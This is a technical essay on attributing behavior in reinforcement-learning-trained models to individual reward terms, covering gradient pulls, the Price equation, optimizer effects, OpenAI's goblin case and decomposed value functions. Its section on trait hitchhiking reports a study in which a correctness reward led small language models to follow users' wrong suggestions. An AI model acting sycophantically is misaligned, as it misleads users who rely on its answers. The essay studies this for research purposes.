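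These experiments compared tasks rather than terms of one reward, which limits what they imply for attribution. Different tasks have different prompts and responses, so almost everything about their gradients can differ. The terms of a composite reward score the same responses, so their gradients combine the same vectors ∇log π(y) and differ only in how much weight each response gets. Norms may therefore be more comparable between terms than between tasks, though two terms can still have different curvatures. The experiments also measured learning gain, which is the change in a task's reward during a run that includes all the tasks, rather than the task's influence on behavior. Wu and colleagues did not retrain with a task left out. A test for reward terms would have to compare the norms recorded during training with the changes in behavior after retraining without each term.

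## Each term's pull on a chosen behavior

The norm of a term's gradient measures how strongly the term pushes on the parameters, but not whether the push affects a particular behavior. A grammar reward could have the largest gradient of all and still leave the rate of short answers where it was. To find out, we need a second gradient, ∇m, which points in the direction that increases the behavior measure m fastest. A term's pull on the behavior is the inner product of the two gradients:

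pull of term i = ∇m · gi

A small step of size η along the total gradient changes m by about η times the sum of the pulls. Unlike norms, pulls have signs and can be added. The KL penalty has a gradient, so it has a pull too.

A developer can compute the pulls of all the terms from a single number for each response:

h(y) = ∇m · ∇log π(y)

The quantity h(y) is the rate at which the behavior increases when training reinforces response y. Substituting the definition of gi gives the pull of term i as Cov(h, wi·ri). A term pulls toward a behavior if it gives higher scores to the responses whose reinforcement increases that behavior.

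### The Price equation

In one special case we can do without gradients. Let f(y) be 1 if response y shows the behavior and 0 if it doesn't, so that m is the average of f. Suppose an update multiplies the probability of every response by 1 + η·(R(y) − mean of R). The new value of m is then

E[f · (1 + η·(R − mean of R))] = m + η·Cov(f, R)

The covariance of f with the total reward is the sum of its covariances with the reward's terms, so each term contributes η·Cov(f, wi·ri). Here f replaces h because reinforcing a response affects the behavior only by changing that response's probability.

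George Price published a more general version in 1970 to describe natural selection:

change in the average trait = Cov(ω, trait) + E[ω · change in trait]

For a language model, ω is the new probability of a response divided by its old probability. The last part is zero if the trait is a fixed property of the text, such as its length. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law*, emphasizes that the equation only describes change and holds whatever the cause.

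*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) applies the equation to reinforcement learning, which it compares to selective breeding. The geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes only for tameness, but within a few generations they also had floppy ears and curled tails. Similarly, a reward term can make a behavior more common without scoring it, if the behavior appears more often in responses that the term scores highly.

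### Pulls in the two-answer model

The table gives the covariance version of each pull for the model with two answers.

| Term | Pull at the start | Pull at the end | Total along the path (points) | Shapley value (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Brevity | 0.75 | 0.020 | 29.6 | 29.8 |
| User rating | 0.75 | 0.020 | 29.6 | 29.8 |
| Completeness | −0.25 | −0.007 | −9.9 | −10.2 |

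A pull of 0.75 means that introducing brevity at 1% of its weight would raise the rate of short answers by about 0.75 percentage points. At the end of training the pulls are 38 times smaller, because nearly all the answers are already short and the rate has little room to change. (If we treat the log-odds as the model's only parameter, the inner products ∇m · gi are smaller still, by the same factor for every term.)

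Neither column shows how many of the 49.3 points each term accounts for. If a developer scaled the whole reward up gradually from zero to full strength and retrained at every scale, the covariances divided by β would give each term's contribution to the next small increase in the rate. The path totals in the table are the sums of these contributions. Economists call them Aumann–Shapley values. They add up to 49.3 and nearly match the ordinary Shapley values here, but the agreement is weaker for larger terms. If brevity and user rating each had an advantage of 10, their path totals would be 26.3 each and completeness's would be −2.6, compared with Shapley values of 28.9 and −7.7.

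Path totals have two practical advantages over Shapley values. Splitting brevity into two identical halves gives each half 14.8 points and leaves user rating's total unchanged, but it would change the Shapley values. Path totals also need far fewer training runs. With policies trained at a quarter, a half, three quarters and all of the reward, plus the starting model, the trapezoid rule gives brevity 29.5 points. Four runs would also be enough for a reward with fourteen terms, although a less smooth path might need more. Like Shapley values, path totals don't predict the effect of removing a single term.

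Adding up the pulls at each step of ordinary training doesn't solve the problem for those runs either, because the totals for a real run depend on when the developer stops counting. The terms and the KL penalty keep pulling against each other after the policy stops changing. With a step size of 0.1, another hundred updates would add 20 points to brevity's total and subtract 33 from the penalty's, although the model would not change.

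### Following a trait through training

Soubki and colleagues tested whether accumulated covariances match measured changes in behavior. They began with a policy small enough for exact calculation, with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. The reward depended on a hidden quality of the action, and a separate trait was either more common among good actions, more common among bad ones, or unrelated to quality. Training made the trait more common in the first case and less common in the second, even though the trait was not part of the reward.

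Their next experiment concerned sycophancy. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions in which a user suggested an answer, and rewarded it only for correctness. Across conditions, they varied how often the suggestion was right, from 10% to 90% of the time. They then tested the models on 512 questions with wrong suggestions, measuring how much more often a model chose a particular wrong answer when the user had suggested it.

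When suggestions were right 50% of the time in training, one of three models ended up following almost every wrong suggestion. When they were right 75% or 90% of the time, two of three did at each rate. The effect of the suggestion stayed near zero for models trained with suggestions that were right 10% or 25% of the time, or with no suggestions. The researchers changed only the suggestions, so this experiment is an intervention. It shows that a correctness reward can produce sycophancy when agreeing with the user is a good way to be correct.

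The accumulated covariances tracked the measured change, with a final error below 0.016 in every condition. A third experiment used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into separately measurable features. For 15 features in a 2-billion-parameter model, the covariance at each update had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured change.

These results are less informative about causes than they look. The researchers computed ω from the model before and after each update, so the equation had to hold, apart from sampling error, whatever caused the update. The ratio ω combines the effects of every reward term, the KL penalty and the optimizer without separating them. Soubki and colleagues describe the method as accounting between checkpoints, not forecasting. At 75% and 90%, for example, sycophancy runs that started from the same model with the same reward ended in opposite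 ways, so the researchers could not have used the covariance at the start to predict which ones would become sycophantic.

To divide a change among reward terms, a developer has to replace ω with the rewards. This again assumes that training changes each response's probability in proportion to its reward.

### When covariance has the wrong sign

The assumption fails because responses share parameters, and some changes to a policy are much easier to make than others. Lin, Fang and Yan (2026), in *Steepest Paths First*, show this with response length. They trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on mathematics problems with a reward for correct answers. Among responses to the same problem, longer ones tended to earn less, so the covariance of length with reward was negative, but responses still became much longer during training.

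The explanation relies on the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much a policy's output probabilities change when its parameters move in a given direction. Lin and colleagues break the behavior and the reward into components along the matrix's main directions. If bk and ck are the components in direction k, then

covariance = b1·c1 + b2·c2 + … + remainder

pull = μ1·b1·c1 + μ2·b2·c2 + …

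where μk is the sensitivity of the policy in direction k. The remainder comes from differences between responses that no small parameter change can exploit. The covariance counts all directions equally, while gradient ascent favors the sensitive ones. Suppose one direction has a sensitivity of 100 and a product of +0.01, and another has a sensitivity of 1 and a product of −0.03. The covariance is −0.02, but the pull is +0.97.

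The researchers computed the pull on log length from the starting checkpoint and compared its sign with how length changed in training. Where the table gives two covariances, they come from separate halves of the data.

| Task | Covariance with reward | Predicted change | Observed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, with the model's thinking mode turned off | −0.0042 | Longer | From 585 to about 964 tokens by step 10 |
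| Logic puzzles | −0.0026, −0.0056 | Longer | 3.2 times as long |
| Mathematics, answers of at most 32 tokens | −0.0070, −0.0063 | Shorter | From 28.8 to 8.0 tokens by step 5 |

The pull had the right sign for all three tasks, and the covariance only for the last. This is encouraging but not strong evidence, since random guessing would get all three signs right one time in eight.

A further calculation supports the role of sensitivity. It replaced the ordinary gradient with a version of the natural gradient, which divides out the Fisher sensitivities and so should behave more like the covariance. This removed 85% to 87% of the predicted lengthening but kept 87% to 96% of the predicted gain in accuracy. Most of the pull toward length therefore came from how easy it was to lengthen responses, not from any need for long responses to earn reward.

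In another experiment, shifting the model's parameters along their most sensitive direction raised accuracy on held-out problems by 13.8 points and made responses 4.2 times as long. The direction had been found without using any rewards, and the size of the shift was chosen to match an earlier training run. Longer reasoning was evidently a habit that the model already had and could easily express. A developer would be wrong to credit the correctness reward with teaching this habit, although the reward did bring it out.

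The prediction assumes plain gradient ascent, but the researchers used GRPO with an adaptive optimizer and rounded the parameters to low precision. When they replayed the first update, its estimated effect on length was slightly negative, and so was that of the GRPO gradient before the optimizer changed it. They say length grew later because small steps in the sensitive directions kept adding up, while the effects of other steps on length did not align consistently. This is plausible, but it means the prediction succeeded for roughly the first twenty steps as a whole, not for the first one.

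### Forecasting the effect of a different reward

A developer usually wants to know how behavior would change under a different reward. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) considers what happens when someone edits the reward at a checkpoint and continues training for a few hundred steps. Its approximation is

change in the behavior ≈ κ · Cov(f, change in the reward)

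with the covariance taken within each prompt and averaged over prompts. Early in training, κ is roughly the step size times the number of steps, and at equilibrium it is 1/β. The calculation requires only sampled responses and their scores under both rewards.

Removing term i changes the reward by −wi·ri, so the formula estimates the effect of late removal without any training. The estimate is most accurate for small edits. For the brevity term in the two-answer model, it extrapolates the slope at full weight and falls far short of the true influence, because the covariance grows as long answers become more common again.

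The same paper defines the "price" of a feature as the average drop in score from deleting it and leaving the rest of the response unchanged. A feature can have a high covariance with the reward and a price of zero, like the foxes' ears. Removing a reward term could therefore make a feature rarer even if that term never rewarded it.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) provides evidence from more runs, using an equation from population genetics. Its inputs are how common a behavior is before reinforcement learning and how many standard deviations its rewards lie above those of the alternatives in the same group. With one constant fitted to a single run, the equation's predicted gains in the components of the reward had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs. With the same constant, it also predicted whether a misbehavior would become more or less common under different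 rewards. Predicting the effect of different rewards is more useful for attribution than accurately describing a finished run, though the correlation of 0.79 leaves more than a third of the variance in the gains unexplained.

### What a one-step account leaves out

A pull describes one small step of plain gradient ascent. Real training takes thousands of steps with a more complicated algorithm, and covariances can poorly predict the change from one step to the next. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, found this for entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next words. In theory, a step of policy-gradient training reduces entropy in proportion to a covariance between the words' log-probabilities and their advantages, so entropy falls when training reinforces words that were already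 likely.

Jin and colleagues recorded two versions of this covariance while training a 7-billion-parameter model in five ways. Both the covariances and the changes in entropy fluctuated a lot, and the rank correlations between them were generally small. They suspect the optimizer is responsible, because the theory assumes plain gradient steps and they used AdamW. They did not repeat the training with plain gradient steps to check, so measurement noise could also be the cause.

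#### The optimizer

Frank writes a general update as

Δθ = M·f + b + ξ

where f is the force (here, the gradient of the reward), the matrix M rescales it, b is a bias such as momentum, and ξ is noise. (This f is unrelated to the behavior indicator used above.) Plain gradient ascent uses the force without rescaling it. Adam, from which AdamW derives, divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients and adds momentum from earlier steps.

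Rescaling the gradient, as Adam does, can reverse a pull. Suppose a model has two parameters, ∇m is (1, −1.5) and the reward's gradient is (4, 1). The pull is 4 − 1.5 = 2.5, so plain gradient ascent would increase the behavior. Adam's first step moves the parameters in the direction (1, 1), which changes the behavior at a rate of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the behavior decreases.

A developer can partly correct for this by applying the optimizer's current rescaling to each term's gradient before taking the inner product. The corrected pulls still add up, apart from momentum, which would require a separate running average for each term. However, they describe only the update that took place. Removing a term would change the typical gradient sizes, and therefore the rescaling of all the other terms.

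#### Clipping

Clipping changes which responses affect the update. Jin and colleagues varied the clipping limits. With the default limits and four updates per batch of responses, entropy ended at 0.018. When they raised the upper limit from 0.2 to 0.28, which lets unlikely words gain more probability, it ended at 0.54, thirty times higher. The reward was the same in both cases, so no division of it into terms could explain the difference.

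Clipping also explains the result of Shao and colleagues, who strengthened a model's habit of reasoning in code by training it with random rewards. A random reward itself has an expected pull of zero, because its expected covariance with every behavior is zero.

#### Later rounds of training

An update also changes the responses that the policy will learn from next. Rachum and colleagues discuss this limitation for data attribution, which scores each training record by how much it contributed to an outcome. An existing version for PPO takes the inner product of the outcome's gradient and the gradient of the record's part of the training loss. They propose using a behavior measure as the outcome, but have not implemented the idea. If the measure were tailgating, the scores would identify the stretches of driving that taught a car to follow too closely.

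Each of these record scores is a quantity closely related to h(y), multiplied by the record's advantage. An unnormalized advantage is a sum over reward terms, so a developer could also split each score among the terms to see which term pulled toward the behavior and in which situations. But the scores cover only the current round of training. Rachum and colleagues point out that an update may lead the agent to collect better data later, and the method doesn't count that benefit.

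For example, suppose a robot has one reward for approaching a door and another for opening it. At first it never reaches the handle, so neither term has any pull on opening. The robot learns to reach the door from the approach reward, then learns to turn the handle from the opening reward. Adding up the pulls over training gives nearly all the credit to the opening reward, but leave-one-out retraining would show that the robot needs both rewards to learn to open the door.

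Training can also produce a behavior by another route when a developer blocks the one with the strongest pull. Lin and colleagues repeated their mathematics training while preventing the model from changing along the six most sensitive directions they had identified. Responses still grew from about 580 tokens to between 1,070 and 2,320, so the large pull in those directions did not mean that lengthening depended on them. Accuracy rose by 15.6 points instead of 26.4.

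### Why summaries lost their emotion

*Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues, 2026) uses gradient attribution to study why language models that learn to summarize through reinforcement learning tend to drop emotional language. It trains models on Reddit posts and news articles and measures how much the sentiment of their summaries varies. The variance was 0.210 for the initial supervised model and 0.121 after standard training with PPO.

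One study split the gradient into parts from the reward model, the KL penalty and clipping, and gave each part attribution scores on words that carry emotion. Its published figures don't support its main result, that the KL penalty accounts for about 82% of the negative attribution on these words.

| Component | Positive share | Negative share |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| KL penalty | 0.18 | 0.82 |
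| Clipping | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Each row adds up to 1, so the 82% is the negative part of the KL penalty's own attribution, not the penalty's share of all negative attribution. If the reward model's scores totaled 100 in absolute size and the KL penalty's totaled 10, the negative parts would be 58 and 8.2, and the penalty would account for only 12% of the two combined. We would need the actual totals to compare the components, and the table doesn't include them.

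The scores are hard to interpret. The method adapts integrated gradients, which adds up derivatives along a path, as the path totals for the two-answer model do. The derivatives should be taken with respect to the quantities that change along the path, but the formula multiplies the change in the model's parameters by derivatives with respect to a word's log-probability. For the KL loss as the paper defines it, that derivative is 1 for every word, so the formula as printed can't distinguish emotional words from any others.

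The paper's interventions are more informative, but their results are puzzling. As the penalty strength rose from 0.05 to 0.1 to 0.2, the variance fell from 0.184 to 0.121 to 0.073. A KL penalty pulls the policy back toward the supervised model, so a stronger penalty should bring the variance closer to that model's 0.210, and a strong enough one would restore it completely. Krasitskii and colleagues argue that the penalty suppresses rare words, but that doesn't explain the drop, because the penalty is zero for a policy that uses those words exactly as the supervised model does. The implementation may differ from the formula, or the measure may respond to something else.

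Reducing only the penalty on emotional words by 30% raised the variance to 0.158, and reducing it by 50% raised the variance to 0.167. These changes recovered at most about half of the lost variance, and they are better evidence than the attribution scores that the penalty, as implemented, contributed to the loss. No run removed the penalty entirely, so its full influence wasn't measured. Models trained by direct preference optimization, which has no clipping step, also lost variance, so clipping can't be necessary for the loss.

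### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is the best-documented attempt to trace a behavior of a deployed language model to one reward signal. The behavior was harmless: the company's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The habit grew again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI noticed that it was concentrated among users who had selected the Nerdy personality.

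The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so mentions per response were about 78 times as frequent with the personality as without it. This correlation doesn't yet tie the mentions to a reward. The Nerdy prompt asked for playful language and told the model to enjoy the strangeness of the world, which could have produced the goblin mentions by itself. People who chose the personality may also have asked different questions from other users.

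#### Comparing outputs for the same task

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited.

This comparison gives the sign of the covariance between the word and a reward term. If a share p of the outputs for a task contain the word, the covariance is p(1 − p) times the difference between the term's average scores with and without the word. Comparing outputs for the same task rules out the possibility that the difference arises because some tasks both make the word more likely and earn high scores.

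This is still a correlation, because outputs that mention goblins may also be more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favored the playfulness. Deleting the creature from each output and scoring it again would test whether the mention itself raised the score. The 76.2% is also a share of datasets and doesn't show how large the differences were. But even an incidental association is enough for training to spread the word, so whether the reward favored goblins as such matters little to the question of influence.

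The covariance also helps explain why the habit developed slowly. While a word is rare, p(1 − p) is close to zero, so the word's probability increases very little at each step. The relative increase is nearly constant, however, so a steady reward makes the probability grow exponentially.

#### Spread to other prompts

The Nerdy reward applied only to training samples with the Nerdy prompt, but the model also mentioned goblins to ordinary users. OpenAI tracked samples with and without the prompt during training and found that goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both. It concluded that the habit had probably transferred from the samples with the prompt to those without it.

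The pull ∇m · gi can explain why "goblin" also became more common without the Nerdy prompt, because we can compute ∇m on ordinary prompts and gi on Nerdy ones. If the same parameters affect the word in both settings, reinforcing it in one raises it in the other. A shared parameter would also explain why the word's frequency rose by the same proportion in both settings, since adding 1 to the log-odds of a rare word multiplies its frequency by about 2.7, whether it started at 1% or 0.01%. The covariance shortcut can't explain the rise without the prompt, because the Nerdy reward was absent from those samples, so its covariance with goblins was zero.

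OpenAI did not report computing such gradients, and two rates that rise together could share another cause. To show that the transfer occurred, the company would have to repeat the training without the Nerdy reward and check whether goblins still become more common in ordinary samples.

#### Persistence in the next model

In mid-March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and mentions of goblins by GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. The drop confirmed that many of these mentions had depended on the Nerdy option. It could not show which reward had created the habit, because retiring the option changed how people used the model and not how it had been trained.

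OpenAI also removed the reward signal from training and filtered out training data that contained creature words. These changes would test the explanation, but OpenAI did not report how often a model trained after them mentioned goblins, and their separate effects would be hard to tell apart. GPT-5.5, which had started training before the investigation found the cause, launched without the Nerdy personality and still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had without that personality. For Codex, OpenAI added an instruction not to mention goblins, which suppressed the mentions without removing their cause.

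The habit could survive because outputs from one stage of training became examples for another. Reinforcement learning rewarded a playful style, and some of the rewarded outputs contained the word "goblin". OpenAI then used model outputs for supervised fine-tuning, which made the model even more likely to use the word. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin", as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

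Finding the words in the data shows that this route existed, but not how much of the habit came through it. Measuring that would require fine-tuning GPT-5.5 on the same data with and without the creature examples. A leave-one-out experiment that covered only GPT-5.5's reinforcement learning could easily miss the Nerdy reward's influence, because both versions would start from a model that had already learned to mention goblins from its predecessors' outputs.

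## Separate value estimates for each term

Value estimates predict how much reward the trained agent will get from each term after each action it could take. A pull instead measures how a reward term changed the policy during training.

Suppose a car in a racing game swerves. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) points out that it may have swerved to get closer to the goal or to avoid an obstacle. An ordinary value function doesn't show which, because it predicts only the total return. A component value function predicts the future return from only one term, under the policy trained on all the terms. If swerving improves the prediction for the crash penalty and leaves the prediction for progress unchanged, the car probably swerved to avoid the obstacle.

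### Why the values add up

Let Qi(s, a) be the expected return from term i, before weighting, if the agent takes action a in situation s and then follows its policy:

Qi(s, a) = E[ ri at step 0 + γ·(ri at step 1) + γ²·(ri at step 2) + … ]

The composite reward at every step is the weighted sum of the terms, and the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. Therefore

Q(s, a) = w1·Q1(s, a) + … + wn·Qn(s, a)

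The split is exact for any policy, however strongly the terms interact during training, as long as all the components average over the same futures. They must therefore all describe the same policy.

Suppose a car has a reward for speed and a penalty for crashing. At a junction it can take a detour or a narrow bridge, and on the bridge it can drive slowly or fast. The table gives the undiscounted expected return from each term.

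| Route | Speed | Crash penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Bridge, slowly | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Bridge, fast | 8 | −10 | −2 |

The best policy takes the detour, and would cross slowly if it were on the bridge. Under this policy, the component values at the junction are 5 and 0 for the detour, and 4 and 0 for the bridge. They add up to the correct totals of 5 and 4.

### Components that describe different policies

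Separate value estimates predate their use in explanation. *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) describes an agent built from simpler subagents, each with its own reward and learning process. Each subagent reports its value for every action to an arbitrator, which picks the action with the largest total. If the subagents learn with Sarsa, each updates its estimate using the action the whole agent takes next, and the agent's policy becomes globally optimal. If they use Q-learning, each updates its estimate using the next action that would be best for its own reward, and the agent's policy is suboptimal.

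van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, chose the second kind of update because it can make learning easier. Their network has one output, or head, for each reward term. Each head learns the best return that an agent could get from its own term, and the agent acts on the sum. In the bridge example, the speed head values the bridge at 8, which requires driving fast, and the crash head values it at 0, which requires driving slowly. The sum is 8, so the agent chooses the bridge over the detour. Once there, it compares 4 for driving slowly with −2 for driving fast, drives slowly, and gets 4 instead of the 5 it could have had.

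The researchers knew that the sum is generally inconsistent with the best policy, but accepted this in exchange for faster learning. Their architecture achieved above-human scores in the video game Ms. Pac-Man. It also clearly outperformed a standard method with an identical network in a grid where an agent collects five fruits from ten possible locations. The architecture had one head per location in this task, and its best version estimated every component under a policy that acts at random. Those values add up exactly, but they describe the random policy rather than the agent that acts on them.

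The inconsistency matters much more for explanation. Juozapaitis and colleagues trained the architecture on a small grid with cliffs, a monster, gold with a reward of 10, and a treasure with a reward of 15 that ends the episode. Directly below the treasure, the agent walked into a wall repeatedly until time ran out. The component values showed that waiting a step lowered the treasure head's estimate by only 1%, because the agent could still take the treasure right afterwards, while the gold head's estimate still included the reward for fetching the gold. The agent could not do both, because taking the treasure would end the episode before it reached the gold.

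Still, a head that has learned well correctly estimates what an agent could earn if its reward consisted of that term alone. The speed head's values of 8 and 5 correctly predict that a car trained only on speed would take the bridge. Training on speed alone is the same as retraining without the crash penalty only because this reward has two terms. If it had more, removing the crash penalty would leave other terms besides speed.

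#### Three ways to update a component

After an action that leads from s to s′, the three methods move Qi(s, a) toward different targets:

- Hybrid Reward Architecture: ri + γ·Qi(s′, the action that is best for term i)
- Sarsa: ri + γ·Qi(s′, the action that the agent actually takes next)
- Decomposed Q-learning: ri + γ·Qi(s′, the action with the largest total)

Juozapaitis and colleagues recommend the last of these. They prove that if an agent keeps a table of values and tries every action often enough, its policy converges to the optimum and every component converges to its correct value under that policy. In the grid with the treasure, the decomposed estimates from this method and from Sarsa ended up almost exactly right, while those from the Hybrid Reward Architecture remained far off. *Reward-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes a similar correction in a two-legged robot controller,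 so that all of its components describe one policy. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) notes that another method, RD², also uses the action with the largest total.

Sarsa has a subtler problem, because its estimates include the consequences of the random actions that agents take to explore during training. Suppose the car on the bridge picks an action at random 10% of the time, so that it drives fast 5% of the time. The crash component for the bridge is then −0.5 instead of 0, although the car would never drive fast there once exploration is switched off after training. A developer who saw this value might conclude that the bridge is dangerous for the trained car.

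### Explaining a choice between two actions

Component values become an explanation when we compare two actions. Juozapaitis and colleagues define the reward difference explanation for choosing a1 over a2 as the list of differences

Δi = wi·[ Qi(s, a1) − Qi(s, a2) ]

with one entry for each term. Positive entries are reasons for a1 and negative entries are reasons against it. In the two-answer model there is only one decision, so the value of an answer is simply its reward. The differences between the short and the long answer are 0 for format, 3 for brevity, 3 for user rating and −1 for completeness.

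A long list can overwhelm a reader, so the paper also defines a minimal sufficient explanation, which has two parts. Let d be the total size of the negative differences. The positive part is the smallest set of positive reasons that outweighs them:

MSX⁺ = the smallest set of terms whose differences add up to more than d

The negative part explains why that set can't be any smaller. Let v be the sum of the differences in MSX⁺ without its smallest member. Then

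MSX⁻ = the smallest set of negative reasons whose total size is more than v

For the short answer, d is 1, so either brevity or user rating is enough by itself. In both cases, v is 3 − 3 = 0 and the negative part is completeness. The explanation is therefore "brevity outweighs completeness" or "user rating outweighs completeness". The paper breaks such ties by lexicographic order, so if the terms are in alphabetical order, the explanation includes brevity and omits user rating. A reader who sees only the winning set will think brevity was decisive.

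The tie shows that the terms are redundant. When the differences are unequal, a developer can use the full list to find redundancy. Deleting a group of terms from the sum reverses the preference exactly when their differences add up to more than the total difference, which is 5 here. Brevity and user rating each have a difference of 3, so deleting either one preserves the preference, but deleting both removes 6 and reverses it. This agrees with the retraining results, where the model still preferred the short answer after either term was removed but not after both were.

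#### What one action can reveal

Differences between two actions' value estimates for a term avoid the main weakness of the term's share of the reward, because anything the term adds equally to both actions cancels out. Potential-based shaping should therefore have a difference of 0 for every pair of actions when its guarantee applies.

Juozapaitis and colleagues found that the estimated values of shaping terms differed greatly between actions in Lunar Lander, a simulation of landing a spacecraft. The reward includes 100 for landing safely, −100 for crashing, small penalties for using fuel, and shaping terms for angle, leg contact, speed and distance from the landing pad. When the trained agent fired its main engine close to the pad, the minimal sufficient explanation consisted mainly of the speed and distance terms. The explanations for other decisions were similar, and the researchers concluded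 that the true objectives hardly influenced the agent. The differences between actions mean that either the shaping terms didn't meet the conditions of the guarantee or the estimates were wrong.

The small differences for landing and crashing are weaker evidence than they seem. Each difference measures the effect of a single action, after which the agent follows its usual policy, and a skilled agent can correct one bad action. If failing to fire the engine for one step lowers the chance of a safe landing from 99% to 98.9%, the landing and crash terms together change by only 0.2, even though the agent might never have learned to land without them.

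Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, ran into the same problem with simulated cars. They wanted to show people what would have happened if a car had acted differently, and first picked moments when the values of its actions differed most. But after the one forced action, the car returned to its original path, so the videos of the actual and alternative outcomes were almost identical. They suggest forcing a sequence of actions instead.

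The bridge example shows a more serious failure. At the junction, the crash penalty's component value is the same for the detour and the bridge, because the car would cross the bridge slowly and safely. Deleting the penalty from the sum leaves the detour with a value of 5 and the bridge with 4, so the detour still ranks higher. But a car retrained without the penalty would take the bridge and drive fast, for a return of 8. The crash penalty is therefore entirely responsible for the detour, but comparing component values at the junction attributes none of the decision to it.

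### The influence metric

*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to measuring behavioral influence with component values. Its method applies to actor-critic algorithms, which train a policy network (the actor) alongside a value network (the critic). The method gives the critic one output per reward term, updates each output with its own term, and adds the outputs when improving the policy.

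Soft actor-critic (SAC), a popular algorithm for robot control, trains two critics and uses the lower estimate to guard against overestimation. Estimating each term separately complicates this step. Suppose one critic predicts 5 and −1 for two terms, and the other predicts 2 and 3. Taking the lower number for each term gives 2 and −1, a total of 1, although the critics' own totals are 4 and 5. The adapted algorithm therefore takes all its predictions from the critic with the lower total. It also uses a gradient correction to keep the terms' gradients from interfering with each other in the critic. Over eight simulated control tasks, it did slightly better than SAC, while the naive version did clearly worse. It trains more slowly, though. On one task it managed 26 training steps per second, compared with 142 without the gradient correction and 174 for SAC.

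#### From retraining to a gradient

The paper starts from a definition based on retraining. The optimal influence of term i in situation s is

‖ π*(s) − π*without i(s) ‖

where π*(s) is the action of the best policy for the full reward and π*without i(s) is the action of the best policy for the reward without term i. Actions here are lists of numbers, such as the forces on a robot's joints, and the bars measure the distance between them. This is behavioral influence with training run to the optimum and the action in one situation as the behavior.

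Computing it would require a new policy for every term, so the researchers make two approximations. The first replaces retraining with a single step of policy improvement. It deletes term i from the sum of the component values and finds the action that is now best, while the values still describe the old policy. The second replaces the search for the best action with a small step of size λ uphill. The influence becomes

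λ·‖ ∇Q(s, a) − ∇Q without i(s, a) ‖

where the gradients show how the values change with the action, and not, as in the calculation of a pull, with the policy's parameters. To compare terms, the researchers divide each term's influence by the sum over all terms and call the result fractional influence.

An illustration in the paper, with three terms and a two-dimensional action, shows why measuring influence is better than looking at the size of a term. The first term contributes a large value that is almost the same for every action, so its slope and influence are both close to zero. The second has high influence because without it the policy would move toward the peak of the third. The third has low influence because the second outweighs it.

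#### What each approximation loses

The first approximation fails in the bridge example because one step of policy improvement without the crash penalty still selects the detour at the junction. The same step changes the best action on the bridge from slow to fast, but the trained car never visits the bridge, so an average over the situations it meets would miss this change. The choice at the junction would change only after a second round, with values recomputed for the new policy, and enough of these rounds amount to retraining.

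The second approximation also loses information. The value without term i is the total minus that term's part, so the difference between the two gradients is wi·∇Qi(s, a). A term's influence therefore depends on how steep its own weighted value is, and the other terms matter only through the policy they helped produce.

Suppose a robot chooses a single number a. The component value is −a² for an effort penalty and −9(a − 1)² for a progress reward. The total is highest at a = 0.9. Deleting the effort penalty moves the best action to 1, a change of 0.1, and deleting the progress reward moves it to 0, a change of 0.9. But at 0.9 the slopes of the two components are −1.8 and +1.8, so the metric gives each term an influence of 50%.

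At the peak of the total value the slopes must cancel, so when only two terms have a slope, they must have equal influence, whatever the numbers. With more terms, none can have more than half of the total influence. In the paper's illustration, the third term is nearly flat, and the other two can differ as much as they do only because the marked action isn't exactly the best one. They can also differ when an action is at the limit of its range. Dividing each slope by the curvature of the remaining terms would correct the numerical example, since 1.8/18 is 0.1 and 1.8/2 is 0.9, but curvatures are harder to estimate than slopes.

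Fractional influence also doesn't show when terms are redundant. If we treat the probability of a short answer as the action in the two-answer model, each reward term's slope is the difference between its values for the two answers. Brevity and user rating then have fractional influences of 43% each, completeness has 14%, and the remaining term has 0%. Completeness gets a positive share because the metric is unsigned. If brevity and user rating each had an advantage of 10, their shares would rise to 48% each, although removing either one and retraining would then change almost nothing.

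### Lunar Lander and Bipedal Walker

MacGlashan and colleagues use the metric mainly to find problems during training. In Lunar Lander, they averaged fractional influence over ten training runs. The landing reward had almost no influence at the beginning, when the agent rarely landed. The crash penalty's influence started large and later declined, which suggests that the agent first learned not to crash. The shaping terms for position, angle and speed kept a large influence throughout, which the researchers take as a possible sign of overreliance on shaping. Several other terms never had much influence, and retraining without them would test whether they can be dropped.

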